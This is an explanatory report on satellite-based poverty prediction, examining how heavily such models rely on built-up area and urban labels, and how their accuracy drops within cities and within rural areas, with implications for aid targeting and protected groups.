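# Built-up area in satellite poverty prediction and its correlation with race, religion, age and other protected characteristics

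## How satellite images are turned into poverty maps

A satellite poverty map estimates wealth or poverty for every small area of a country or continent. To make one, researchers train a machine-learning model on places where a household survey has measured living standards, then run it on satellite images of places that no survey team visited. They call the model's estimates "predictions", although the estimates concern the present.

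Some governments and aid agencies now use these maps to decide where help goes. But much of what the models detect in an image is how built-up a place is, and urban and rural populations often differ in ethnicity, religion and age. If a map's errors differ between urban and rural areas, they can affect some of these groups more than others.

### Why surveys leave gaps

Poverty statistics start with interviewers going from door to door, which is slow and expensive. A widely used source is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of standardised household surveys in poorer countries. One year's survey in one country typically costs $1.5 million to $2 million, according to Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, and official poverty figures often come out months or years late. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning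 to predict poverty*, counted 39 African countries that ran fewer than two nationally representative poverty surveys between 2000 and 2010, including 14 that ran none.

The supply of survey data has since shrunk. The US government paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) for some forty years and stopped in early 2025. This affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries, according to Abdel Ghany's written evidence to the UK Parliament (2026). An emergency grant from the Gates Foundation runs until June 2028, and PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reported 15 surveys under way in May. Having fewer surveys makes satellite maps more attractive as a substitute, but it also leaves less recent data for training and checking them.

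### From survey clusters to a map

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) used a simple procedure to train models for ten countries.

Poverty mapping begins with survey clusters, small groups of neighbouring households that the survey team interviews together. A cluster is roughly a village in the countryside or a neighbourhood in a city. Each of the DHS surveys in the study covered 20,000 to 60,000 households in 1,000 to 5,000 clusters. Averaging household wealth gives one figure per cluster, and the survey supplies one pair of coordinates for each cluster.

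The DHS deliberately shifts those coordinates to protect respondents' privacy. It moves urban points by up to 2 km and rural points by up to 5 km, except for 1% of rural points, which it moves by up to 10 km (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013, *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy*). The imagery therefore has to cover a wide area around each point. Aiken and colleagues matched each DHS cluster with 16 to 88 small image tiles. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) used a 6.72 km square for each of about 70,000 clusters in 38 African countries. Much of such an image shows land and buildings where nobody was surveyed.

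Software then converts each tile into a row of numbers, its features. Aiken and colleagues had 4,000 of these and averaged them over the tiles belonging to a cluster. The last ingredient is a regression that links features to wealth. Write $x_i$ for the features of cluster $i$ and $y_i$ for its measured wealth. The prediction is $\hat{y}_i = b + w \cdot x_i$, and ridge regression picks the constant $b$ and the weights $w$ that minimise

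$$\sum_i (y_i - b - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The left-hand sum grows with each prediction error, and the right-hand sum penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a regression with 4,000 features and sometimes fewer clusters than features could reproduce the survey almost perfectly but be useless anywhere else. The researchers set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by testing values within the training data.

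They fitted the model on a random 75% of places, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this with 100 different random splits. To make a map, one then computes the features for every tile in the country, applies the model's weights to them, and colours each tile according to the result.

Because the procedure uses no theory of poverty, the model can give a large weight to any visible pattern that correlates with wealth in the survey, whether or not that pattern has anything to do with why people in an area are poor.

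### Where the features come from

Research groups differ mostly in how they extract features from satellite images. Some measure identifiable features such as roads, buildings and vegetation. The University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, an account of a December 2025 paper led by the geographer Gary Watmough, favours this approach because users can see which features drive an estimate. However, the approach often relies on local expertise and is hard to apply at large scale.

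The main alternative uses a neural network to derive the features from raw pixels. It grew out of work on night-time lights. Economists had used brightness at night as a stand-in for economic activity, which works tolerably well for whole countries but badly among the very poor, whose surroundings are dark nearly everywhere. Daytime images contain far more detail, but a single survey often covers only hundreds of locations, too few to train a large network directly.

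Jean and colleagues worked around the shortage in three steps. They started with a network that could already detect edges and corners because it had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They retrained it to estimate night-time brightness from daytime images, a task for which labels exist worldwide. Then they used ridge regression to predict survey data from the network's internal features. The models explained 55 to 75% of the variation in household assets across five African countries. Parts of the network had learned to respond to urban areas, roads, water and farmland, though nobody had labelled these in the images. The models' advantage over night lights was smallest among the poorest clusters. On average, they explained 4 percentage points more of the variation in consumption than night lights did for clusters below the international poverty line,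 and 10 points more for clusters below twice that line.

Later models kept the same basic approach but changed the imagery, network design or training. In 2020, a Stanford team used free public imagery to map poverty in villages across Africa, as Stanford University's *Using satellites and AI to help fight poverty in Africa* describes. Pettersson and colleagues use a transformer, a network design suited to sequences, on series of daytime and night-time images. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, first train their model, Tempov, on three million pairs of images without any survey data.

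Aiken and colleagues took their features from MOSAIKS, a general-purpose system whose network has random, untrained weights. Each feature measures, in effect, how strongly the tile matches one random visual pattern. Among thousands of these patterns, enough track something useful, and the same table of features can be used for many different prediction tasks. They used survey data only in the regression.

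Built-up area can enter a prediction as a count of buildings, a pattern that a trained network has learned, or a texture that random filters happen to match.

### What the maps estimate

Official poverty statistics in poor countries are usually based on consumption, the value of what a household buys or uses up over a period. A household counts as poor if its consumption is below a poverty line. Measuring consumption takes long interviews, so the DHS instead records what households own and computes a wealth index from that.

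The index combines assets such as televisions and bicycles, building materials, and the type of water supply and toilet, according to the DHS Program's *Wealth index*. Principal components analysis, a statistical procedure, finds the weighted sum of these items that captures as much of the difference between households as possible. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within each survey, so they rank households within a country but do not measure amounts of money. Pettersson and colleagues use a variant, the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for households with none of the listed assets to 100 for those with all of them.

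Rutstein (2008), in *The DHS Wealth Index*, argues that the index reflects long-term economic standing better than spending does. The paper also addresses the complaint that the original index was "too urban". Electricity and piped water raise a household's score, but many rural areas have neither, and the original index did not count land or herds. In Bolivia's 2003 survey, the average score was 0.61 in urban areas and −0.93 in rural areas. Rutstein interprets this as a real gap in wealth, and most of it surely is, but the choice of items may account for some of it. The DHS later added questions on land and livestock.

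The ground truth, the survey measure used for both training and testing, is therefore itself sensitive to infrastructure. A model that predicts a wealth index well may predict consumption less well. Jean and colleagues found this in their models, which explained only 37 to 55% of the variation in consumption. A check within a single Ugandan survey suggested that the difference came from the outcome being measured, not from how the surveys were run.

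### How researchers score accuracy

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Take four neighbourhoods, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100, and two invented maps of them.

| | Measured wealth | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood B | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Neighbourhood C | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Neighbourhood D | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| R² | | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

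R² is the share of the variation in measured wealth that the predictions account for. Measured wealth averages 30, and the squared differences from that average add up to 1,000. Map 1's errors are 10, 5, 5 and 10, and their squares add up to 250. R² is therefore 1 − 250/1,000, or 0.75. A map that gave every place the average would have an R² of zero.

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only the order of places from poor to rich. If there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a place's true and predicted rank and $n$ is the number of places. Map 1 has the order right, so it scores 1. Map 2 swaps B and C, so it scores 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

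Map 1 also shrinks estimates towards the mean, so poor places look less poor than they are and rich places less rich. Whether this does harm depends on how the map is used. A programme for the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would still correctly select A, but a programme for every neighbourhood below 15 would select none.

Pettersson and colleagues reach an R² of 0.75 on real data, about as good as any published result, but a high R² across a continent can still leave a lot of uncertainty about a given village. The range that should contain a neighbourhood's true value nine times out of ten is typically 28.7 points wide. For an average neighbourhood, it runs from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with a television and a refrigerator. When neighbourhoods below 20 points were classed as poor, the model's best single estimates put 20% of the truly poor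 ones above that line.

### Built-up area, urban labels and growing cities

"Urban" has three different meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse. One is built-up area, the share of land covered by buildings and similar structures, which is visible in an image and varies by degree.

The official urban label is a yes-or-no administrative classification that each country defines differently. Aiken and colleagues take this label from the survey and call it "urbanization". A dense village can be officially rural, and a municipality that counts as urban can contain a lot of farmland. The shifted coordinates can also pair an urban cluster with an image of fields. DHS Program staff wrote on the programme's user forum that they catch glaring errors, such as a rural point in the middle of a city, but do not otherwise keep urban points on urban land because they lack detailed maps of what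 each country counts as urban.

In work on poverty maps, urbanisation normally means how urban a place is at a given moment, and in practice often just whether it is labelled urban or rural. Demographers often use the word to mean the growth of cities, a change over time that an image from a single date cannot show.

### Who uses the maps

The clearest case is Togo's Novissi programme, which paid emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic. It used satellite imagery to help find the poorer cantons (local districts) and mobile phone records to pick individuals. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) reports that the rural programme's approach identified 47% of poor individuals, compared with 33% when people were chosen only by where they live (geographic targeting). Phone data contributed to that result, so it doesn't measure the satellite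 step alone. The 15% of people in households without a phone risked missing out however good the predictions were.

Aiken and colleagues (2023) listed the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi as two more countries where satellite maps had informed the geographic targeting of social assistance. They also wrote that statisticians use the maps to estimate district figures between surveys, and that researchers use them to evaluate development programmes by comparing predicted wealth across places or years. *Planetary Causal Inference* (Sakamoto, Jerzak and Daoud, 2024) documents growing interest in such cause-and-effect studies. The Asian Development Bank has worked on maps for Indonesia and the Maldives, which Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis* presents as an ongoing study.

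Satellite data is still used only to a limited extent in poverty monitoring and decision-making, according to a University of Edinburgh account from the end of 2025. Pettersson and colleagues tested their method for allocating aid only in simulation.

### From built-up area to unequal treatment

Aiken and colleagues gave two reasons for studying how the models' errors differ between urban and rural areas. Earlier work had found that built-up area was a key predictor in these models, and many protected characteristics (traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment), including race, age and religion, correlate with urbanisation. Together, these suggest that a map could disadvantage an ethnic or religious group even if the model was given no data on ethnicity or religion.

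Getting from the observations to that conclusion takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence. First, the predictions have to rely heavily on built-up area. Second, this reliance has to make one kind of place come out too rich and another too poor; a model could depend on buildings and still err equally in both directions. Third, the group in question has to live disproportionately in the places that come out too rich, which may well vary by country. Fourth, the errors have to change who gets aid, which depends on the cut-off and the budget.

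Indirect discrimination is the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, so an unequal outcome does not automatically qualify. Aiken and colleagues tried to correct unequal outcomes by adjusting predictions and cut-offs separately for urban and rural places. They found that this can help in some countries, but only with reliable information on which places are urban.

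## How much of a poverty prediction rests on built-up area

Aiken and colleagues cited two studies, one of Sri Lanka and one of 23 African countries, for the premise that built-up area is a key predictor. The claim that built-up area dominates the predictions is stronger, and whether it is true depends partly on what "dominates" means.

Saying that a poverty prediction rests on built-up area could mean that built-up area alone predicts wealth almost as well as the full model does, or that the full model would do much worse without it. The first can be true without the second because places with many buildings also tend to have more roads, more cars and brighter lights at night. A model that loses its measure of buildings can recover much of the same information from these other features.

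In an invented example, a model using only built-up area has an R² of 0.40, one using only roads has 0.35, and one using both has 0.45. Built-up area alone then reaches 89% of the joint model's R², but removing it from the joint model lowers R² by only 0.10, to 0.35. Someone could therefore use the same results to argue either that built-up area dominates the prediction or that it doesn't.

### Dividing the credit in Sri Lanka

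The most detailed figures come from Engstrom, Hersh and Newhouse (2017), in *Poverty from Space*. They studied 1,291 administrative divisions, each roughly a village, across 3,500 square kilometres of Sri Lanka. From images with pixels about half a metre wide, they extracted buildings, cars, roads, roof materials, types of farmland and shadows. They added measures of texture, which describe patterns such as edges and regular grids without identifying any object. They also included each division's land area and official urban label, which did not come from the images.

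The measure of poverty was partly estimated by a model, because the national household survey had interviewed only about eight households per division, too few for a local poverty rate. The team estimated consumption for every household in the 2011 census, using characteristics that both the census and the survey had recorded. They then calculated each division's average consumption and the share of its people below each of two poverty lines, set at the 10th and 40th percentiles of national consumption.

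They then ran a lasso, a form of regression that discards variables that add little, and fitted an ordinary linear regression to the variables it kept. R² was between 0.61 and 0.62 for the three outcomes, and only slightly lower on divisions held back for testing. In the journal version, Engstrom, Hersh and Newhouse (2022) gave wider ranges for the variation explained, 49 to 61% for consumption and 37 to 62% for poverty rates. The shares below come from the 2017 draft.

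To divide the credit among overlapping features, Engstrom and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among contributors. It measures how much R² rises when a group of variables joins the model, and averages that gain over every order in which the groups could join. For a group $g$ out of $k$ groups, the contribution is

$$\phi_g = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\left[R^2(S \cup \{g\}) - R^2(S)\right]$$

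$S$ runs over every set of the other groups, including the empty set. The bracket is the gain in R² from adding $g$ to $S$, and the fraction weights these gains so that every order of adding the groups counts equally. The contributions always add up to the R² of the full model. In the invented case, built-up area adds 0.40 if it is added first and 0.10 if it is added last, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. Roads contribute the remaining 0.20.

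The table gives the Sri Lankan results for average consumption, as percentages of the variation that the model explains.

| | Main decomposition | With night lights added |
|---|---|---|
| Building density | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| Shadows | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Official urban label | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| Roads | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Land area of the division | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Cars | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Vegetation | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Farmland | 4.1 | 3.3 |
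| Roof materials | misprinted | 11.7 |
| Texture | misprinted | 8.9 |
| Night lights | not included | 12.1 |

Building density here combines the percentage of land under buildings with the number of buildings. It accounted for a smaller share of the prediction for poverty rates than for consumption, at 19.5% for the higher poverty line and 14.8% for the lower one. Shadows accounted for about 14% throughout, and the urban label for about 10%.

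The draft contains mistakes that make these numbers less reliable, though they don't change the overall picture much. In the main decomposition, the rows for roofs and texture exactly repeat the rows for land area and the urban label, and the columns add up to between 95 and 98 instead of 100. The decomposition with night lights has distinct rows that add up to 100. Its values for land area and the urban label are close to those in the main decomposition, so the roof and texture rows are probably the wrong ones. Engstrom and colleagues also write that building density, shadows and vegetation together account for 39 to 45% of the explained variation, but their table gives 37 to 41%.

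Building density is the largest contributor to the explained variation, but its share is always below a quarter. It accounts for about 14% of the total variation in consumption. For the lower poverty line, once night lights are in the model, roof materials contribute as much as building density, at 13% each.

Counting only building density is too narrow, because vegetation, night lights and the urban label also separate town from country, and shadows may too. Together, these five features account for 49 to 55% of the model's explanatory power in the second decomposition, depending on the outcome. This excludes roads and cars, which are also partly urban. A sceptic could fairly say that about half of that power comes from signs of how urban a place is, but not nearly all of it.

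Shadows are hard to classify. Engstrom and colleagues included them as a stand-in for building height. With the other features held constant, an increase in shadow of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between divisions) went with a poverty rate 7.9 percentage points higher at the higher poverty line, although taller buildings might be expected to go with wealth. The researchers suspect that the shadows partly reflect tree cover. The same increase in building density went with a poverty rate 8.1 points lower, against an average rate of 33%. For the number of cars and the share of roads that are paved, the differences were a little over 2 points.

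Engstrom and colleagues also refitted the model on only the poorest fifth of divisions and got an R² of 0.55, or 0.49 on held-out divisions, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 for the full sample. This is further evidence against the idea that the model mainly distinguishes towns from villages. If it did, it should fail among the poorest divisions, which include few rich towns.

This evidence comes from one country, Sri Lanka, and about 46% of the sample's population lived in officially urban areas, compared with 18% nationally. A more even mix of urban and rural areas gives urban features more differences to explain. But the official label was years out of date, and some divisions classed as rural had come to look urban, which probably lowered the label's share.

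### What an African neural network responds to

The second study that Aiken and colleagues cited, *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020), is much larger but gives less detail about individual features. It used surveys of more than 500,000 households in 19,669 African villages and urban neighbourhoods. Yeh, Perez and colleagues trained one neural network on daytime images and another on night-time lights, then combined the two with a ridge regression. In countries left out of the training data, the combined model's predictions explained 70% of the variation in wealth on average, and at least 50% in every country.

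They attribute "some" of this accuracy to telling richer urban areas from poorer rural ones, and add that the model also picks up differences in wealth within each kind of area. Much of its predictive power came from separating richer places from poorer ones, and less from separating the poor from the nearly poor.

The direct evidence for urban features is visual. Yeh and colleagues found that some of the network's internal filters responded to urban areas and others to farmland, water or desert. Jean and colleagues had found much the same in their earlier network. Such visualizations show that a network can detect cities, but not how much weight the final regression gives to them. A network trained only on ordinary photographs might respond similarly to the edges and blocks of a city, without any connection to poverty.

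Comparing inputs gives stronger, though indirect, evidence. A network given only night lights did almost as well as the combined model, and so did one given only daytime images. Yeh and colleagues infer that the two sources hold similar information about where wealth is. Even a very simple method that estimated a place's wealth by averaging the measured wealth of the places with the most similar brightness came close. Night lights don't show roofs, crops or road surfaces, so these features must either add fairly little to a map of African wealth or overlap with the information in brightness.

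Brightness depends on electricity as well as built-up area. Whether a home has electricity is one of the items in the wealth index that Yeh and colleagues used, so night-lights data partly measures what the model is supposed to predict. However, the combined model's predictions do not simply rise with brightness, since in southern Nigeria the model did not predict high wealth from bright gas flares at oil fields where wealth was not high.

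In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the average brightness of night lights alone explained only 11 to 15% of the variation, and Engstrom and colleagues thought that it followed population density more closely than poverty. Differences between the two studies could account for some of the gap between their results. The Sri Lankan regression fitted a straight line to average brightness in a small part of one country, and Yeh and colleagues also found that a straight line did much worse than their more flexible methods. Engstrom's team predicted consumption, while Yeh's predicted household assets. Still, the Sri Lankan result shows that a measure of population density can be a poor guide to living standards, at least over short distances.

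Brookings' *monitoring poverty from space* compared the Sri Lankan work with Stanford's approach for Africa and listed the features that mattered most in both, which were building density, building materials, roads, the type of farmland and bodies of water. At least three of the four features besides building density reflect more than how much land has been built on.

### How far the urban label gets in ten countries

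Aiken and colleagues' data can also be used to test how well a place's official urban or rural status alone predicts poverty. The data cover Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. The image features and the type of regression were the same in all ten countries, so differences between countries cannot come from a network training better in one place than in another.

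Differences between the countries' results can come from the data, which varied by country. For seven of the countries, the researchers used DHS clusters and the DHS wealth index. For Mexico, they built an index from twelve household assets and averaged it over 2,446 municipalities. For the US, they used household income in 2,331 census areas, and for India, estimated consumption in about 63,000 villages, towns and groups of villages. The images were all from 2019, but the surveys ranged from 2010 to 2019.

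In an appendix, Aiken and colleagues report how strongly measured wealth correlates with the urban label in each country. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in wealth that the label alone accounts for, and it can be compared with the R² of the full satellite model. They also trained a model to estimate from the images how likely a place is to be urban. The middle column gives the squared correlation between that estimate and wealth.

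| | Urban label alone | Estimated probability of being urban | Full satellite model (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Colombia | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Honduras | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Indonesia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Kenya | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Nigeria | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Philippines | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Mexico | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
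| United States | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

In the top four countries (Peru, Colombia, Honduras and Indonesia), a label marking each place as urban or not achieves 85 to 89% of the R² of a model with 4,000 image features. The share is 39% in Mexico, 24% in India and 16% in the United States. If "dominates" means that urban status alone would do nearly as well as the full model, then it dominates in the top four countries, but not in Mexico, and clearly not in India or the United States.

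The table compares these scores but does not show that 0.59 of the Peru model's 0.69 came from distinguishing urban from rural places. The model never received the urban/rural label, and it may have predicted part of the gap between urban and rural places wrongly and offset that error by predicting other differences correctly.

The figures still limit how much of a model's accuracy can come from the urban-rural gap. The squared correlation between wealth and the urban-rural label is the share of the variation in wealth that lies between the average urban place and the average rural place. Any accuracy beyond that share must come from differences among urban places or among rural places. Such differences account for at least 0.41 of the 0.49 in the United States, 0.40 of the 0.66 in Mexico and 0.10 of the 0.69 in Peru. In Peru they make up 0.41 of the total variation in wealth, so the urban-rural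 gap could account for anywhere from 0.28 to 0.59 of the model's 0.69. Narrowing that range requires separate tests among urban places and among rural places.

Built-up area can matter even where the urban label is only weakly correlated with wealth. A city centre and a leafy suburb are both urban, but a model can tell them apart by how much of the land has buildings on it. The middle column, which uses the estimated probability of being urban, gives some idea of how much this matters. In Nigeria, this probability correlates with wealth much better than the true label does (0.71 against 0.57 before squaring), and the same is true to a lesser extent in the Philippines and Mexico. This is probably because a half-built-up town can get a probability between those of a village and a city, instead of being grouped with one or the other. By this measure, Nigeria's model looks a good deal more dependent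 on urban appearance, at 0.50 out of 0.65 compared with 0.32 using the label.

In the United States, the images identify officially urban areas almost perfectly, so nearly every estimated probability is likely to be close to zero or one and to add little to the official label. The low figure of 0.08 therefore rules out heavy reliance on the official urban-rural distinction, but predictions could still rely heavily on how densely built each urban area is.

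Some of the differences between countries also reflect how each one defines its categories and units. Mexico counts a municipality as rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. This definition is based on where people live rather than how the land looks, and the images predicted the label less well in Mexico than in any other country. In India, 94% of the units were rural, and a label that is the same for nearly every place cannot account for much variation, whatever its connection with wealth. Aiken and colleagues suggest that how India's units are drawn may partly explain the low correlation.

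Rank correlations lead to a similar conclusion. In Honduras, ranking places by how urban they look gives a rank correlation with measured wealth of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the wealth model. In Indonesia the figures are 0.71 and 0.78. Outside India and the United States, the wealth model's correlation is higher by 0.07 to 0.26, with the largest gap in Mexico. In India and the United States, the gap is nearly 0.5.

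The image features help to explain why the predictions depend so much on urban status. Aiken and colleagues combined the 4,000 features into two dimensions, which captured 90 to 98% of the variation among places. Urban and rural places differed along these dimensions before any model was trained on wealth data. A regression trained on a limited number of survey clusters tends to rely on the largest differences in its inputs, and the ridge penalty strengthens this tendency. Aiken and colleagues describe information about poverty beyond urbanisation as "present but often limited".

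This evidence supports calling built-up area "a key predictor", and in some countries it supports a considerably stronger claim. It also suggests that the extent to which satellite models rely on urban appearance varies. Across the ten countries, the models tended to be more accurate where wealth and the urban label were more closely related. Yeh and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and a country's level of urbanisation, but that is a different comparison, because a highly urban country can still have cities that are hardly richer than its villages.

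### Whether newer models rely on urban form less

Tempov, a recent model from Zheng and colleagues that covers most of Africa, is a good test of whether more capable models rely less on buildings. Using 42,993 survey clusters from 34 countries, it reached an R² of 0.63. The 70% reported by Yeh and colleagues is a squared correlation, a more forgiving measure that ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Tempov scored 0.68 on that measure, but the two results are still not directly comparable because the teams used different surveys and tests.

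Zheng and colleagues plotted Tempov's internal features and found that they clearly outlined urban structures, road networks and patterns of farmland. The training may encourage this. The model learned from pairs of images from around 250,000 human settlements, with each pair showing one place in two different seasons. It had to produce similar features for both images, which rewards attention to buildings and roads over leaves and crops, which change more between seasons. The researchers list road connectivity and building density among the patterns they wanted it to learn.

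Tempov can track changes in wealth, but this leaves open whether it relies on buildings any less than older models do. With full census data for training, it explained 69% of the variation in how much wealth changed over ten years in Malawi, and 46% in Mozambique. Older models that estimated the level of wealth well often did little better than chance at this. A model can get many wealth levels right just by identifying cities, but most cities were already cities ten years earlier, so predicting change takes something more. The result therefore shows that Tempov does more than recognise fixed urban areas. It could still be relying on new construction, because places that gain buildings may well be the ones that gain wealth.

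Another approach uses general-purpose AI models that can interpret images and need no training on survey data. Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o high-resolution images of 608 survey clusters in Tanzania, two at a time, and asked which place was wealthier. They tested all 184,528 possible pairs and got usable answers for 157,771. They then used a statistical method to combine these answers into a single ranking, much as chess players are ranked from their game results.

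GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking in the DHS wealth index. A conventional model using expert-defined features scored 0.59, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A neural network trained on Tanzanian survey data scored 0.78. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

When the researchers simply asked the model which image was wealthier, its answers were unreliable. They therefore told it to look at the quality of buildings and roads, the number of floors, greenery or well-kept areas, and amenities such as paved roads and power lines. Most of these are more common in towns, so if the ranking favours places that look urban, the researchers' list may be the reason. The experiment cannot show which features the model would have relied on without that list.

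The images that the model ranked among the wealthiest typically showed green vegetation and a town- or city-like layout, while those it ranked among the poorest showed dry, thinly settled land. Sarmadi and colleagues found that the model ranked some poor places as wealthy because they looked like the other images at the top. It also ranked some places as poor that were wealthy according to the survey, even though they were densely built. These places had small, tightly packed structures and little greenery. The ranking therefore depended on more than how much of the land had buildings on it. Some of the mistakes may also come from the survey's shifted coordinates.

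The clearest case of heavy reliance on buildings is a regression described in a supplement to *High-resolution wealth maps reveal Africa's nonlinear trajectory of development and inequality*. It gave building area a weight of 0.505 and building density a weight of 0.471. These weights are not shares of explained variation, so they can't be compared with the 15 to 22% from Sri Lanka. The model was simple enough for the research team to see a problem in its weights and fix it. They considered the weight on density far too high because it could make crowded informal settlements look wealthy, so they halved it to 0.235 and left the weight on building area unchanged.

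They made that change because of what they knew about cities, even though the original weights had given the best fit of the methods they tried, with an R² of 0.56. The lower weight also applies everywhere, so it reduces the estimated wealth of dense, prosperous districts as well as slums. Distinguishing the two requires information other than density.

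## Why accuracy falls within cities and within the countryside

A satellite poverty map can rank places across a country well but still do badly at distinguishing between city neighbourhoods or between villages. Part of the reason is arithmetic and applies to any imperfect measure of poverty. The rest comes from what satellite images show, how surveys record locations and possessions, and where each country draws the line between urban and rural.

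### Variation between groups and within them

Suppose a country has two villages with wealth scores of 10 and 20, two towns with scores of 40 and 50, and two parts of a city with scores of 70 and 80. The country counts its towns as rural, so average wealth is 30 in rural places and 75 in urban ones.

The total variation in wealth splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2 + \sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y_g)^2$$

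Here $y_i$ is the wealth of place $i$, $\bar y$ is the national average, and $\bar y_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ places in group $g$, urban or rural. The first term on the right measures how far apart the two groups are, and the second measures how much places differ within each group. In the example, the total is 3,750, of which 2,700 is between the groups and 1,050 is within them.

A model given only whether a place is urban or rural does best by predicting 30 for every rural place and 75 for every urban one. Its squared errors add up to 1,050, so its R² is 1 − 1,050/3,750, or 0.72, which would be a very good result in this field. But it makes the same prediction for every place in a group, so its R² within each group is zero. An aid agency using it to choose among the four rural places would do no better than choosing at random.

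Real models know more than this, but the same arithmetic shows how much of their national score survives once the urban-rural gap no longer counts. Let $B$ be the share of the variation that lies between the two groups. The model's errors stay the same, but there is less variation to compare them with. For the two groups taken together,

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1-\frac{1-R^2}{1-B}$$

The table gives this formula's results for the ten countries Aiken and colleagues studied, with $B$ set to the squared correlation between wealth and the urban label. The results are approximate because the published correlations are rounded averages over many test samples.

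| | R² nationally | Implied R² within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| United States | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Peru's model has a slightly higher national score than Mexico's, but its score within groups is less than half as high. Indonesia's model scores fairly well nationally but explains very little once the urban-rural gap is removed.

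R² can be lower within groups even when the errors are no larger. As Pettersson and colleagues point out, R² measures accuracy relative to predicting the average, which works better in a group whose members are alike. Any imperfect measure would have a lower R² within such groups for the same reason. If enough random error were added to Peru's true wealth figures to lower their correlation with the truth to 0.83, the same as the satellite model's, the correlation within groups would be about 0.69. A fall of that size is therefore not evidence that a model relies on buildings. In the United States, where the urban-rural gap is small, the same exercise lowers the correlation by only about 0.01.

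### How well the maps do in one kind of place

Aiken and colleagues tested their national models separately on urban and rural places. They also simulated aid programmes for the poorest fifth of places, either nationwide or within one of the two groups. The ranges below run from the worst country to the best.

| | Whole country | Urban places | Rural places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
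| Share of the poorest fifth correctly identified | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

In every setting, the maps did better than choosing places at random, which would find 20% of the poorest fifth. But a rural programme using them in the country where they were least accurate would miss 62% of the places it was meant to reach. Programmes limited to cities or to the countryside are fairly common, and a national accuracy figure would make their managers too confident in the maps.

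In every country, the rank correlation within urban areas, within rural areas, or both was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Urban places were harder to rank in seven countries, and rural places were harder in Colombia, Peru and the United States. The urban-rural gap in the United States is too small to explain the result there. Incomes may vary less among rural areas, or the images may show less of what separates richer rural areas from poorer ones.

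Models tended to be more accurate nationally where wealth was closely related to the urban label. Within urban or rural places, this tendency disappeared and may even have reversed. One would expect this if much of the extra national accuracy came from the wealth gap between urban and rural places.

Sri Lanka provides the clearest evidence that poverty can be inherently harder to predict in cities. Engstrom and colleagues trained separate models for 393 urban and 898 rural divisions, so the gap between officially urban and officially rural divisions could not raise either model's accuracy. R² was 0.45 for the urban model and 0.66 for the rural one, or 0.41 and 0.64 on held-out divisions. The urban model's errors were also larger, at roughly 15% of consumption compared with 11%, so a smaller spread of wealth in cities can't fully explain its lower R².

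The separate Sri Lankan models also suggest why a single national model may predict poorly within cities and within the countryside. The number of cars was about three times as strongly linked to consumption in urban divisions as in rural ones. Greener divisions were poorer in the countryside but, if anything, richer in cities. A national linear regression has only one weight for each feature, so it may underestimate consumption in prosperous, leafy suburbs because greenery is linked to poverty in the countryside.

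Accuracy does not fall sharply everywhere. *Poverty Mapping Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reported an R² for Mexico of 0.44 across all surveyed areas, 0.40 in urban areas and 0.44 in rural ones. The small difference is consistent with the urban label accounting for only about a quarter of the variation in Mexican wealth.

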